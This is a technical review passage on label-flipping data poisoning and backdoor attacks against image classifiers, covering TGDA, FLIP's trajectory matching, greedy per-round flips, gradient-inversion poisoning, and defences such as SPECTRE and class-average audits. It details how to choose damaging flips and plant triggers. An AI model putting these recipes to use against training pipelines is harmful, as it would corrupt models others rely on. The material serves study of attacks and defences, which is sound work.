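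A separate network takes an image and its label and produces a poisoned image. The attacker trains this network instead of adjusting each image individually, so a larger budget does not slow the calculation. The attack leaves labels correct, so it shows how well differentiation can work against deep networks, but not how well optimised label flips would work.

The comparison below uses injected poison equal to 3% of the training set and gives drops in test accuracy in percentage points. The victim models were trained from scratch on mini-batches. MetaPoison, an attack by Huang and colleagues, averages over several surrogate models.

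| Data and victim | Clean accuracy | Fixed label flips | Back-gradient | MetaPoison | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | – | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | – | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.11 | – | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | – | 1.30 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | – | 2.05 | 5.54 |

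(These drops follow from the reported accuracies. The paper itself prints 0.09 in place of 0.11 and 1.13 in place of 1.30.)

Back-gradient optimisation took 2,153 hours against the convolutional network on MNIST, or about 1.7 hours for each of its 1,260 poisoned images. TGDA took 75 hours and did ten times as much damage. Lu, Kamath and Yu also found that two earlier attacks became weaker as the training set grew, even when the poisoned share stayed the same. Back-gradient's success on 1,000 digits is therefore weak evidence that it would work on realistic data sets.

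On MNIST, the label-flip baseline followed a fixed rule, changing label $y$ to $10-y$. As printed, the rule leaves every 5 unchanged and turns 0 into 10, which isn't a class, so it may contain a mistake. The baseline also didn't optimise which images to use or which labels to give them. The tiny drops therefore show that these injected flips did little harm, but not that the most damaging 3% would be equally harmless.

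Injecting as many flipped examples as there were clean ones lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on the three-layer network and 0.07 on the convolutional one, so the researchers may have used random flips for this baseline test. If every 3 also appeared with the label 7, the two labels would be equally common, and a network should struggle to tell which was correct. With random wrong labels, the correct label would be nine times as common as any other, which fits the small drop much better.

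An attacker must also choose which wrong label to assign. For a multi-class SVM, Lu, Kamath and Yu recommend the wrong class with the highest score. For non-convex models, they suggest the class with the largest training loss, but only as a rule of thumb. These rules can give opposite answers. If a network assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 to three classes, and the first is correct, the SVM rule selects the second class, while the loss rule selects the third, whose loss is 3.9 compared with 2.5 for the second. A model learns a wrong label more easily when the label is close to its current prediction. Which label does more damage depends on the rest of the training data, so an attacker would do better to estimate each class's effect than to rely on either rule.

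The experiments show that the attacker must account for retraining. When the surrogate never updated during the attack, TGDA lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by only 0.02 points. With one surrogate update per attack step, accuracy fell by 1.01 points, and with 20 updates it fell by 1.50.

Standard defences had limited success. The gradient-based filter SEVER reduced the damage to the three-layer network from 1.50 to 1.32 points, and to logistic regression from 2.79 to 2.13. Removing the 3% of examples with the highest loss barely helped, as expected when the labels are correct. Flipped labels tend to have a high loss early in training, so these results don't show how well flipped labels would evade a loss-based filter.

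### Averaging over surrogate runs

A slope from one surrogate depends on its starting weights and how its training data was shuffled, so an attacker can average the slopes from several surrogates. Averaging favours flips that work across many training runs over flips that happen to suit one run.

How much averaging helps depends on how much the runs have in common, and it achieves nothing if they have nothing in common. Suppose each candidate's slope is the sum of a part shared by all runs and a run-specific part with three times the standard deviation, both normally distributed. An attacker who chose the top candidates from one run would achieve about 32% of the shared effect they could achieve if they knew the shared part exactly. Averaging 24 runs would raise this to 85%, and averaging 100 would raise it to 96%.

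Averaging can't remove the randomness in the victim's own training run. A set of flips that causes ten points of damage in half of all runs and none in the other half averages five points, which is better than a set that always causes four. But the attacker may prefer the smaller, more reliable effect because they get only one attempt. Reliability matters most when the aim is an error on one input.

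The experiments don't isolate the benefit of using more surrogates. Lu, Kamath and Yu ran MetaPoison with 24 surrogates, and it did much less damage than TGDA, which trained one surrogate alongside the attack. But MetaPoison differentiated through only two training steps, and Huang and colleagues had designed it for targeted attacks. A fair test would vary the number of surrogates and keep everything else the same.

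Over three runs, TGDA's damage had a standard deviation of at most 0.09 points, so an availability attack can be fairly consistent without averaging. A mismatch in architecture mattered more. On MNIST, poison designed for the convolutional network lowered that network's accuracy by 1.11 points, while poison designed for the three-layer network lowered it by 0.62 and poison designed for logistic regression by 0.27. Adding more surrogates with the wrong architecture might not close this gap. An attacker unsure of the architecture could average over several architectures, but these tests covered only small models on MNIST.

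Averaging also multiplies the computation needed for each gradient. Jha and colleagues reduce this work by matching individual training steps recorded from surrogate runs, so they never backpropagate through a whole run. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi report that optimised flips consistently beat random ones at equal budgets, including on neural networks, but their attacker sees the current weights each round and doesn't have to predict them.

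## Choosing flips that imitate a backdoored model's training steps

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and labels them with the target class, so the network learns to connect the trigger with that class. Jha and colleagues showed that changing labels alone can create the same connection, even when no training image contains the trigger. Their attack, FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison), is a fixed-set attack built around individual mini-batch steps. The attacker first trains a model with an ordinary backdoor, then searches for labels that make training on clean images take similar steps. Cazenavette and colleagues introduced this technique, called trajectory matching, in 2022 for dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small one.

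### Recording the expert models

In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the attacker wants the network to classify trucks with a trigger as deer. The trigger is usually faint sinusoidal noise across the whole image. The attacker copies all 5,000 training trucks, adds the trigger to the copies, labels them "deer" and adds them to the clean training set. A network trained on these 55,000 images is an "expert", and each of its batches of 256 contains about 23 triggered trucks.

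The attacker trains 50 experts for 20 epochs each, saving their weights every 50 batches, for a total of roughly 4,000 sets. Every expert has its own starting weights and batch order. The attacker uses the experts only to calculate labels, and the victim trains a separate model for the full 200 epochs.

### Matching one step at a time

The attacker picks one of the saved sets of weights, $\theta_k$, and takes two separate training steps from it. One step uses a batch with triggered trucks and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the same batch without the trigger, with the attacker's soft labels in place of the recorded ones, and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker then adjusts the soft labels to reduce

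$$\mathcal L=\frac{\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2}.$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the two end points, and the denominator is the squared length of the expert's step. Without the denominator, steps from early training would dominate because their gradients are much larger. With plain SGD, the learning rate cancels and the loss becomes $\|g_u-g_p\|^2/\|g_p\|^2$, where $g_p$ is the gradient on the poisoned batch and $g_u$ is the gradient on clean images with the attacker's labels. This loss is 0 if the gradients are equal, 1 if $g_u$ is zero, and 2 if they have the same length but are at right angles.

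The one-layer classifier from earlier shows how changing labels can imitate the effect of a trigger that none of the images contain. An image $x$ with soft label $q$ contributes $(p-q)x^\top$ to the gradient. Adding a trigger $t$ to a truck and labelling it "deer" gives $(p-e_{\text{deer}})(x+t)^\top$, which includes the term $(p-e_{\text{deer}})t^\top$. The attacker can approximate this term with clean images, because a weighted sum of them can come close to $t$ and their labels determine the weights. In a deep network, the Jacobian replaces $x$, so the images that help the attacker need not look like the trigger.

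This step is also easier to optimise than the full bilevel problem. At fixed weights, $\phi_{k+1}$ is linear in the soft labels, so the loss is a convex quadratic in them, and so is its average over all the saved steps. Finding the soft labels is therefore a kind of least-squares problem, even though the networks are not convex.

The attacker adjusts a score $\tilde\ell_{i,c}$ for each image and class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The scores start at a constant $C$ for the correct class and 0 for the others. If $C$ is too large, the softmax's gradient is close to zero and the labels hardly change. If it is too small, the starting labels are far from correct and the two training steps differ even on images unrelated to the trigger.

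Each update differentiates through only one training step, so the attacker never has to store a whole training run or backpropagate through it. Jha and colleagues estimate that an attacker who uses one expert needs about 10 minutes of GPU time to train it and 40 minutes to find the labels.

### From soft labels to flips

A crowd worker has to submit a single class, so the attacker must round the soft labels. For each image, let $w$ be the wrong class with the highest score and $y$ the correct class. FLIP ranks the images by the gap

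$$h_i=\tilde\ell_{i,w}-\tilde\ell_{i,y}.$$

The attacker flips the labels of the $m$ images with the largest gaps, changing each from $y$ to $w$. For example, if a truck image has scores of 2.0 for truck, 3.5 for deer and 0.5 for ship, then $h_i=1.5$, and the image would be relabeled "deer" if selected.

Rounding discards most of the adjustments that made the steps match, but flipping the highest-scoring images still gave a much stronger attack than flipping random or low-scoring ones. Jha and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for changing many labels, but it brought little or no improvement.

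### When the victim leaves the expert's path

If every step matched perfectly, a victim that started from an expert's weights and used the corresponding batches would follow that expert exactly and acquire its backdoor. In practice, matches are imperfect, and small errors can accumulate. Suppose each step multiplies the existing gap between the two models by $r$ and then adds $\epsilon$. After one epoch of 196 steps, the gap is $86\epsilon$ if $r=0.99$, but $603\epsilon$ if $r=1.01$. The attacker also matches steps only at weights the experts visited, and the victim may never come near them.

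Jha and colleagues expect the backdoor to weaken gradually as the match gets worse, provided training is not too chaotic, but they don't prove this. They suggest that short expert runs work well because later checkpoints are further from the victim's path. Their results support this only when few labels are flipped. With 150 flips, success on triggered trucks was 17.0% when the experts trained for one epoch, 12.4% for 20 epochs and 8.1% for 50. With 1,000 flips, one epoch gave 85.0%, while 20 and 50 epochs both gave 99.4%. Later checkpoints are evidently useful with more flips, even if the victim drifts away from them.

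The experts do need some training. Matching steps at random starting weights gave only 12.1% success with 1,000 flips, less than relabelling random trucks.

### Results against simpler label-only attacks

With 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, FLIP made a ResNet-32 classify 99.4% of triggered test trucks as deer. Clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 90.68%, a loss of 1.7 points, although the paper's abstract gives 1.8. The table compares FLIP with two simpler attacks. One relabels random trucks as deer, and the other relabels the trucks whose pixels have the largest inner product with the trigger. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the percentage of triggered trucks classified as deer, both averaged over ten victim models.

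| Flips | FLIP | Trucks most like the trigger | Random trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 91.7% / 87.2% | 91.6% / 9.2% | 91.7% / 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 90.7% / 99.4% | 90.7% / 17.9% | 91.0% / 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 89.9% / 99.8% | 89.8% / 32.0% | 90.0% / 23.0% |
| 2,500 | – | 87.8% / 51.3% | 87.6% / 42.9% |
| 5,000 | – | 82.8% / 94.8% | 83.0% / 94.9% |

For the same number of flips, all three attacks lower clean accuracy by almost the same amount, but the choice of which labels to flip largely determines whether the trigger works.

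The last row is misleading as a measure of backdoor success. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images of trucks, so with 5,000 flips the simpler attacks relabel all of them. The network then classifies trucks as deer with or without the trigger, and clean accuracy falls by more than nine points because a tenth of the test images are trucks. These attacks have erased the truck class instead of installing a backdoor, so the row is poor evidence for Jha and colleagues' claim that the simpler attacks need about ten times as many flips as FLIP.

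FLIP also lowers accuracy mainly on trucks. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind Sample Thresholding, found that accuracy fell by 1.7 points on average but by 13.3 points on the source class. With ten equal classes, the source class accounts for about 1.3 of the 1.7 points. The class-by-class check that Dahme recommends would therefore be much more likely to reveal the attack than a check of average accuracy.

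The attack's success depends heavily on the trigger. A small black-and-white patch in each corner gave 95.3% success with 300 flips, while a trigger that changes only three pixels gave just 29.9% even with 1,500. Larger networks were also harder to attack. With 1,000 flips and the sinusoidal trigger, the success rate was 81.2% on ResNet-18 and 48.0% on VGG-19. When the attacker wanted triggered images of every other class to be classified as deer, 1,000 flips gave 88.9% success.

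Other label-only attacks avoid having to imitate a given trigger by choosing one that already occurs in the data. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the attacker scores each image by a weighted sum of the pixels in its bottom-right corner, relabels the highest-scoring images as the target class, and can later raise any image's score with a small change. Xu and colleagues train a generative network to find a natural variation, often in colour, that a victim can learn easily. They report over 90% attack success on CIFAR-10 while reducing accuracy by less than half a percentage point, although they give the trigger generator each image's true class in their tests. An attacker who needs a particular trigger can't use either method.

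### Unknown weights, batches and data

None of the victim models in these experiments used the attacker's starting weights or batch order. FLIP is therefore stronger evidence than the tabular experiments with FALFA that an attacker can calculate useful flips before mini-batch training begins. FLIP's goal makes this easier, because a backdoor has to work on triggered trucks in general rather than on one particular test image.

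Averaging over many experts turned out to matter little:

| Experts | 300 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 80.7% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 59.7% | 88.5% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 54.4% | 89.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

With one expert, the attacker sees only one set of starting weights and one sequence of batches, yet the attack's success rate at 1,000 flips drops by less than two points. This suggests that most of the useful information is common to all training runs. A single expert also supplies about 80 checkpoints, which may average out some of the noise from individual batches.

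Gradient comparisons suggest how the labels come to carry this information. During the optimisation, Jha and colleagues compared the gradients from the poisoned batch, from clean images with correct labels, and from clean images with the attacker's soft labels. At first, the soft-label gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean one. After about 200 batches, it turned abruptly towards the poisoned gradient, and the matching loss fell at the same time. These seem to be batches of the label optimisation, not of the victim's training, because the soft labels start out almost correct. An epoch had 225 batches, so the turn came before the optimiser had completed one pass through the data. The analysis shows that soft labels can reproduce the poisoned gradient, but it does not track the victim's gradients after the labels are rounded.

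Knowing only some of the training images weakens FLIP much more than having few experts does. In the next test, the attacker sees and relabels only a random part of the training set, while the victim trains on all of it.

| Share of the data known | Success with 1,000 flips | Success with 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.7% | 21.8% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| 60% | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| 80% | 96.6% | 98.5% |

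At 20%, FLIP does no better than relabelling random trucks from the full training set. A fifth of the data contains only about 1,000 trucks, so the attacker has few images to choose from, and the other 4,000 trucks keep their correct labels. Xu and colleagues measured a similar 20.4% for an attacker with a tenth of the data. This seriously limits the attack in crowd-sourced labelling, where a few dishonest workers usually handle a small part of the data.

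Studies disagree on how well FLIP works when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture. Using labels calculated with ResNet-32 experts, Jha and colleagues reached 98.0% success on a ResNet-18 with 1,500 flips, and 40.2% on a pretrained vision transformer when the victim trained only its last layer. Xu and colleagues, also using a 3% budget, found that FLIP worked only when the victim closely resembled the experts, with 3.4% success on a vision transformer. They used images from every other class as sources, whereas the earlier tests with mismatched architectures used only trucks. They were also promoting a rival attack. An experiment that varied both the source classes and the architecture would help explain the difference, but nobody has run one yet.

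### Soft labels from a teacher

In knowledge distillation, the student trains on soft labels, so the attacker doesn't have to round them. The variant softFLIP instead mixes each calculated label $\tilde y$ with the correct one:

$$q=\alpha\,e_y+(1-\alpha)\,\tilde y.$$

Here $\alpha=1$ gives correct labels and $\alpha=0$ gives the full attack. For any $\alpha$ above 0.5, the correct class has the highest probability, so a user who checks only the top class would find no errors.

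On a ResNet-18 with the sinusoidal trigger, softFLIP at $\alpha=0.8$ gave 86.1% success and 93.67% clean accuracy, compared with 94.09% clean accuracy for correct labels. Flipping 1,000 labels gave only 81.2% success and 92.73% clean accuracy. But softFLIP can alter every label in the training set, so it has no comparable flipping budget. It also doesn't always preserve clean accuracy better than ordinary flips. With the corner patches on a ResNet-32, softFLIP at $\alpha=0.9$ reached 100% success at 90.85% clean accuracy, while 500 ordinary flips reached 99.6% at 91.59%.

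The experiments pass the soft labels directly to the student. An attacker who shares a teacher model would also have to make the teacher produce those labels on the user's images. Jha and colleagues do not test how accurately a teacher could do this.

### Where the flips fall and how to find them

Dey and Islam reproduced FLIP with 1,500 flips and examined how to audit the labels before training. In the truck-to-deer attack, 1,297 of the flipped images were trucks and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". In a dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 were dogs and all but one of the new labels were "cat". FLIP's scoring rule doesn't require this concentration, since it ranks the whole training set together and allows any wrong class as the new label. A defence that assumes all the flips lie in one class would miss about 200 in the truck attack.

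Jha and colleagues tested three defences that look for unusual examples in the features of a network trained on the poisoned labels. With 1,000 flips, FLIP's success rate was still 96.3% after a defence based on clustering and 98.4% after one based on principal components. SPECTRE, which first estimates the normal spread of features in a way that resists outliers, reduced the rate to 1.3%. Xu and colleagues later tried nine other defences, and FLIP's success rate ranged from 17.2% to 99.0%.

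Features from the poisoned network are poor for detecting flips because training has already shaped them to fit the wrong labels. Dey and Islam tested this by keeping the detection rule fixed and changing only the features. Their rule counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label, similar to the relabelling defence of Paudice and colleagues. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen flipped image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. On the dog-to-cat attack, the rule scored 0.546 with the poisoned network's features, little better than guessing. It scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels. With features from the same ResNet-32 trained on correct labels, it scored 0.995, so the poor result came from fitting the flipped labels and not from the architecture.

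The most effective audit compared each image with the average features of every class. Let $f_i$ be the image's feature vector, $\mu_a$ the average for the class it is labelled as, and $\mu_b$ the class average that has the largest inner product with $f_i$. The image's suspicion score is

$$f_i^\top(\mu_b-\mu_a).$$

The score is zero when the image fits its given class best and rises as another class fits better. Flipped images distort the averages, so the audit computes each average once, drops the 20% of images in the class that are furthest from it, and recomputes it. The defender deletes the highest-scoring images and trains the model on the rest.

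| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

SPECTRE stops the truck attack, but the defender has to delete a fifth of every class because they don't know which class the attacker targeted. To catch 90% of the labels flipped from truck to deer, SPECTRE deleted 8,555 correctly labelled images, while the class-average audit deleted 69. SPECTRE is much more efficient when the defender knows the target class. On the dog attack, it then caught 82.8% of the flips and deleted 1,739 correctly labelled images, which is close to the class-average audit's result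 of 90% caught and 2,082 deleted.

The new audit also takes less computing time. Passing all 50,000 images through DINOv2 took 278 seconds, about 8% of one training run. SPECTRE first requires a network trained on the poisoned labels, so auditing with it and then retraining takes about two full runs.

A higher detection score did not always mean a safer model. On the dog attack, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average audit (0.959 against 0.951). But when both methods deleted the same number of images, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning, compared with 25.7% after the class-average audit. AUROC measures how well a method ranks the whole training set, but the defender deletes only the top-ranked images.

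The remaining success on dogs seems to depend on how much the two classes overlap. Dey and Islam counted the images in each source class for which at least half of the nearest neighbours belonged to the target class. An attacker could flip the labels of these images without the neighbour audit flagging them. The count was 265 for dogs relabelled as cats and zero for trucks relabelled as deer. Two other pairs had counts of 72 and 82, and the audit left about 24% success on both, the same as for dogs. So the count may show whether an attack can survive the audit, but not how well. Even the evidence for that includes only one pair with a count of zero, out of 29 such pairs among CIFAR-10's 90 ordered pairs. The count also requires correct labels, which a defender doesn't have.

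The audit may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as medical scans or satellite photographs. DINOv2's features separate CIFAR-10's classes well, with nearest neighbours giving the right class 96.3% of the time, but they might not separate the classes in those images as well. Dey and Islam tested only CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 and 1,500 flips, and drew their conclusions from the sinusoidal trigger.

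An attacker who knows the defence can also choose flips that avoid it. In the dog-to-cat attack, Dey and Islam gave the attacker the defender's encoder and scoring code, and had it choose FLIP's best candidates among those that looked normal. The class-average audit then caught only 1.4% of the flips, while the simpler neighbour audit caught 58.5%. But avoiding detection made the attack much less effective. Deleting suspicious images lowered its success by only four or five points, to between 14% and 24%, so even without a defence it succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with 94.7% for ordinary FLIP. This attacker kept the wrong classes that FLIP had already assigned. One who recalculated the soft labels with the audit in mind might lose less of FLIP's effectiveness.

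## Choosing new flips at every training round

FLIP's attacker sets the labels before training and has to guess which weights the victim will pass through. A per-round attacker sees the current weights and can choose new flips each time the weights change. It doesn't have to predict the starting weights or the shuffles, because it only calculates one step ahead. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi derive a rule for choosing the flips at each step.

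### Scoring a flip against the clean gradient

Let $g$ be the gradient a batch would give with its correct labels, and $\tilde g$ the gradient with the attacker's labels. The victim moves its weights by $-\eta\tilde g$. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on the correctly labelled batch by $-\eta\langle g,\tilde g\rangle$, where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. If the inner product is negative, the step raises this loss, so the attacker looks for the labels that minimize the inner product.

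In softmax regression, the gradient has one row per class. With $N$ examples in the batch and $p_{nj}$ for the probability that the model gives class $j$ on input $x_n$, row $j$ of $\tilde g$ is the average of $(p_{nj}-\mathbf 1[\tilde y_n=j])\,x_n$. Write $\Delta$ for the reference direction, which here is $g$, and $\Delta_j$ for its rows. Then

$$\langle\Delta,\tilde g\rangle=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j}p_{nj}\langle\Delta_j,x_n\rangle-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\langle\Delta_{\tilde y_n},x_n\rangle .$$

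Only the last sum depends on the labels. The best label for $x_n$ is the class whose row has the largest inner product with $x_n$, and the gain from switching to it is

$$\Gamma_n=\max_c\,\langle\Delta_c,x_n\rangle-\langle\Delta_{y_n},x_n\rangle .$$

The attacker computes $\Gamma_n$ for every example whose label they can change and flips the labels with the largest positive gains until the budget runs out. With 64 examples and ten classes, this takes at most 640 inner products.

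A step on correct labels would change the score of class $c$ on $x_n$ by $-\eta\langle\Delta_c,x_n\rangle$, so the gain $\Gamma_n$, multiplied by $\eta$, is how much that step would widen the gap between the scores of the correct class and the chosen wrong one. The attacker therefore mislabels the examples on which the model was about to improve most.

For a targeted version, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi set $\Delta=W^{\text{tar}}-W_t$, where $W^{\text{tar}}$ are the weights the attacker wants and $W_t$ are the current weights. Applying the same rule then gives the flips that push the model most strongly towards $W^{\text{tar}}$.

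### Three points and a budget of one

Suppose the reference rows for three classes are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the attacker can reach three examples.

| Input | Correct label | Product with row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Best label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 0 |

With a budget of one flip, the attacker relabels the second point as class 2. With a second flip, the attacker would also relabel the first point. A third flip would go unused because the last point already has the most harmful label.

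The length of an input matters as well as its direction. If the first point were $(20,10)$, its gain would be 10 and the attacker would use the only flip on it. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi scale every image to length one in their experiments, which is common practice with linear classifiers. Without scaling, long inputs can dominate the ranking, which in some settings narrows the attack's advantage over random flips.

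### What the proof covers

Flipping the labels with the largest gains solves the problem exactly, because the objective is a constant plus a separate term for each example, and only the limit on the number of flips links the terms.

The result holds for one round, a fixed reference direction and a server that averages the gradients. It does not show that the final model will be as bad as possible, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi leave the search for a globally optimal attack to future work. They call the rule "per-epoch optimal" in the abstract, but the theorem concerns a single round. They also leave it unclear how often the attacker chooses flips in the experiments. In the pseudocode, the attacker chooses flips for every batch, but in the appendix, the attacker looks at the model once per epoch. An epoch of MNIST's 60,000 training images takes 938 updates at a batch size of 64, so flips chosen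 once per epoch would be optimal for the first update at most.

A best step can also be a poor start, because an attack that raises the loss makes the correctly labelled examples push back harder. The formulas above show how strong the push is. When the reference is the clean gradient,

$$\langle g,\tilde g\rangle=\|g\|^2-\frac1N\sum_{\text{flipped }n}\Gamma_n .$$

Suppose the model gives the correct class probability $p$ on every example in a batch, and every flip has the same gain $\Gamma$ whichever wrong class the attacker picks. Each example then contributes $(1-p)\Gamma$ to the average that makes up $\|g\|^2$, and the flips cancel the clean gradient once they make up a share $1-p$ of the batch. The attacker needs to flip half the labels at $p=0.5$ but only a tenth at $p=0.9$. A small budget therefore does little early in training and mainly limits how confident the model can become.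 A model that gives the correct class probability 0.9 still classifies correctly, so any loss of accuracy has to come from examples that don't fit these assumptions, such as those near a decision boundary.

The one-round argument extends beyond softmax regression because, at fixed weights, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is linear in the labels for any network, as the earlier derivation for a single flip showed. The gain from relabeling $x_n$ as class $c$ becomes $\Delta^\top\nabla_\theta[z_c(x_n;\theta)-z_{y_n}(x_n;\theta)]$, the rate at which the logit of class $c$ rises relative to that of the correct class as the weights move along $\Delta$. For their two-layer network, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi use a simpler rule that treats the hidden layer's outputs as fixed inputs to a softmax regression, and so ignores a flip's effect on the first layer's weights.

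### Results against random flips

The experiments test the attack on logistic regression and a two-layer network, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each model trains for 200 epochs with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, and the results are averages over six runs. Every worker's data come from the same distribution. In the control, an attacker with the same access flips the same number of labels but picks the examples and the wrong labels without using the score.

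The optimised flips generally lowered accuracy more than the random ones on both the linear model and the two-layer network. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi plot the gap as curves but give no summary number, so its size is hard to compare with the results for FLIP or FALFA.

The random-flip control may also be a weaker attack than it appears. If the random flips change every round, as the matched protocol implies, an image with a 10% chance of a flip still has its correct label in about 180 of 200 epochs. Over time, this resembles training on a soft label with a weight of 0.9 on the correct class, and the network never gets a stable wrong label to memorise. Fixed random flips could do more harm to a network able to memorise them. Comparing the greedy attack with a version that computes its flips once and keeps them fixed would isolate the benefit of choosing new flips each round.

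The May 2025 version focused on binary classification and claimed that flipping 0.1% of the labels at each step could cut accuracy by 6%. The current version derives the rule for any number of classes, leads with ten-class results and adds tests against robust aggregation. Its abstract describes the degradation as substantial and no longer gives the 6% figure. That figure would not carry over to the current set-up, because 0.1% of a batch of 64 is less than a tenth of a label and the budget rounds down to zero. With a 0.1% budget, the attacker can flip a label only if the batch has at least 1,000 examples or the attacker chooses from the whole data set.

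### Why access can matter more than budget

On MNIST's 0s and 1s, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi varied the share $k$ of the batch that the attacker could reach and the share $b$ of those labels that it could change. For the same total share $kb$, reaching more of the batch often did more damage than changing a larger share of a smaller group.

Wider access gives the attacker more candidates to choose from. Suppose the gains in a batch of 64 are roughly normally distributed and the attacker may flip three labels. If the attacker can reach 32 examples, the best three have gains averaging about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. If the attacker can reach six, the best three average only about 0.7 above it. An attacker who can reach just three examples can expect only the mean gain, because the score then determines which wrong label each example gets but not which examples to flip.

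In federated learning, a participant can relabel all of their own data, so $b$ can be 1, but they hold only a small part of the total, which is the case where the method helps least. It is more useful to an attacker who has broken into a central labelling tool, because they can access nearly all the data and have a reason to change few labels.

### Reaching the same gradients with altered images

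Much of the interest in label flips of this kind comes from research on gradient attacks, in which a dishonest worker sends the server an arbitrary vector in place of a gradient. Such attacks can ruin a model easily, but they need a system that accepts gradients from outsiders. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, asked whether poisoned images could have the same effect. (The journal version followed in 2025.)

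Their attacker also acts at every step and knows the weights, the update rule and the aggregation method. The attacker does not see the victim's batch, and estimates its gradient from separate data of the same kind. The attacker first computes a harmful gradient, then adjusts the pixels of a few images until training on them produces a similar gradient, and adds those images to the batch. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the network has weights, so an exact match may not exist.

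The most successful version imitates Little is Enough, a gradient attack by Baruch and colleagues. Little is Enough takes the average honest gradient and shifts each entry by a multiple of that entry's standard deviation, far enough to do harm but not so far that the shift stands out from ordinary variation. When 1% of each batch was poisoned, three of four runs of a convolutional network diverged under plain SGD. Two other attacks, which aimed to reverse the average gradient or turn it 90 degrees, only slowed training slightly at 1%.

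The choice of optimiser changed the outcome. Adam rescales each update, and no poisoned-image attack made an Adam-trained network collapse, though training became slower. With 20% poison from the reversal attack, validation accuracy peaked at 61.2% after 34 epochs, compared with 67.1% after four epochs without poison. A small vision transformer trained with an Adam-like method was also vulnerable, but Bouaziz and colleagues had far less success attacking it and needed more poison. Early stopping limited the damage, as did requiring each poisoned image to stay close to a real one.

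A label-flipping attacker has still fewer options, because they can't adjust pixels and each example offers only one gradient per class. Bouaziz and colleagues did try wrong labels in one preliminary test. They trained a small network on 1,000 points of the XOR function, which is true when exactly one of two values exceeds 0.5. They then added copies of a single mislabelled point until it made up 10% of the data, and took one more full-batch step. With the most harmful point, accuracy fell almost to chance. They caution that flipping labels may have an inflated effect in such a simple binary task.

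The results on images make it plausible that much of the damage in gradient attacks comes from repeated access rather than the freedom to send arbitrary gradients. They don't show that changing labels alone would be enough to cause that damage. The failure against Adam also suggests that the greedy rule might fail there, since its proof concerns the gradient and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested it only with SGD.

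### Median, trimmed mean and plain averaging

A server can replace the average with a rule that is less sensitive to outliers. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each entry across workers. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each entry and averages the rest. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested their flips against both rules on the two-layer network, without adapting the attack. Accuracy still fell, and the damage came close to that of Little is Enough.

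Two features of the comparison favour the label attack. First, the trimmed mean removes 10% of the values at each end, but the tests run from 5% to 45% corruption. It is unsurprising that the rule fails above 10%, where it can no longer discard every malicious worker. Second, the corruption percentage means something different for each attack. For Little is Enough, 20% means that 20 of 100 workers send malicious gradients. For label flips, it means that 20% of labels are wrong, and these may be spread over many more workers. The median relies on a majority of workers being honest, and that condition can fail when most workers hold a few flipped labels.

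El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also found that malicious workers' gradients were on average only 0.04% to 2.8% longer than honest ones, so a server could not identify the attacker by gradient length, and clipping unusually long gradients would hardly affect the malicious ones. This may not hold for a more accurate model. In the earlier three-class example, a wrong label's gradient was about 11 times as long as a correct one's when the model gave the true class a probability of 0.9. A well-trained deep network is often that confident, while a linear model on CIFAR-10 rarely is.

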